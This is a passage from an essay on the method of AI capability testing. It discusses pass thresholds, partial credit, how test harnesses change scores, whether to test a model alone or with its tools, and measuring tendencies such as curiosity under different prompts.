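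A better method is to start from cases that most people agree on. The threshold for self-awareness should be low enough to include the shoppers who misunderstood why they had chosen their stockings, and high enough to exclude the grid program. The gap between these two cases may be wide, and any threshold set within it will be partly arbitrary, as the voting age is.

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap thought that when scientists replace a vague everyday concept with an exact one, we should ask whether the new concept is satisfactory, not whether it is right (Joseph Chen, *On the universal definition of intelligence*, 2026). To be satisfactory, it should be exact, simple, useful for science and reasonably close to ordinary usage. For example, zoologists stopped counting whales as fish because the narrower concept was more useful. Defining intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 metres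 would be exact and simple, but nobody uses the word that way. A threshold that admits the grid program also departs from ordinary usage, though less severely.

Testers also have to decide how often a system must succeed to pass. According to *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, GPT-6 could work independently for 12 hours if it needed to succeed only half the time, but for just 70 minutes if it needed to succeed 80% of the time.

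Partial credit can make a similar difference. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned 88.4% of the available marks, but only 49.6% of its answers were complete. Claude Fable 5 scored slightly lower on the first measure and slightly higher on the second. The margins were too small to show which model was better, but requiring complete answers would make both look far weaker.

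A pass mark can also exaggerate differences. The average scores of the best and worst of the six models in *AcademiClaw* (2026) were only 8.8 points apart, but the best passed 55% of the tasks and the worst no more than 40%.

None of these choices follows from a theory of intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) therefore argues that whoever makes them should disclose them, even when the underlying theory is well established.

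### Whether to test the model or the whole system

The same model can also pass a threshold in one harness and fail it in another, as would happen in ARC-AGI-3. *PLE* (2026), a test with 85 engineering tasks, ran most models in seven harnesses. Claude Opus 5.5 scored between 47.3% and 50.6%, so the choice of harness hardly mattered for it. Gemini 4 Argon scored between 31.1% and 43.2%. With a pass mark of 40%, Gemini would pass in five harnesses and fail in two.

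Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people use and because outsiders often can't separate the parts. They admit that this is like saying a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. Also, if a system can search the internet, a history quiz no longer measures what the system remembers. Their partial solution is to give the people in the comparison the same tools.

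Hendrycks and colleagues are more suspicious of such help. They use the term "capability contortions" for strengths that cover up weaknesses, such as a huge context window used in place of long-term memory, and warn that these can make a system look more general than it is. They think using the context window this way fails on tasks that take weeks.

Both positions are reasonable for different purposes. Someone hiring an agent for a short job needs to know only whether it can do the work. Someone who wants to know whether it has a capacity should make the task longer or remove a tool, and see whether it still succeeds. For a minimal criterion, it seems fair to allow a machine the aids we would allow a person. A detective who relies on a notebook is still intelligent, but an exam candidate whose notebook contains the answers hasn't shown that she knows the material.

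### Scoring a tendency that a prompt can change

Curiosity and the choice of goals are tendencies, and instructions can change a tendency without changing the model. Suppose the system that scored 10 for curiosity scores 90 when its instructions encourage it to explore. Its average rises from 60 to 76, its lowest score is now 60, and it passes under every rule in the table.

Sharma (2026), in *Gubernaut*, gives a real example with a different tendency, staying calm under provocation. Sharma put four leading models in a wrapper that monitors how hostile a conversation is and, when necessary, tells the model to respond to the evidence and not to the hostility. Each model judged the replies of all four, which gave 16 comparisons, and the judges found the wrapped version calmer in 15 of them. Sharma makes the wrapper and hasn't yet compared it with a simple instruction to stay calm, so such an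 elaborate design may not be necessary. Still, the experiment shows that a test of temperament can give different results for the same model with and without the wrapper.

A tester should therefore measure a tendency under at least three sets of instructions: one that encourages the behaviour, one that discourages it, and one that doesn't mention it. The results under encouragement show whether the system is capable of the behaviour. The results when the instructions don't mention it are the best measure of the tendency, so the system in the example should keep its score of 10.

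No instructions are completely neutral, since even telling a model to be helpful may encourage it to stay on task. The tester can partly correct for this by using several differently worded prompts and reporting the range of results. If the system explores under only one prompt, the exploration is probably due more to the wording than to the system.

Instructions to stay on task should not count against a system when judging its curiosity. A curious child may sit still through a lesson because her teacher told her to, then spend the break turning over stones. A machine that stays on task when told to and investigates when free to would have the same kind of curiosity.
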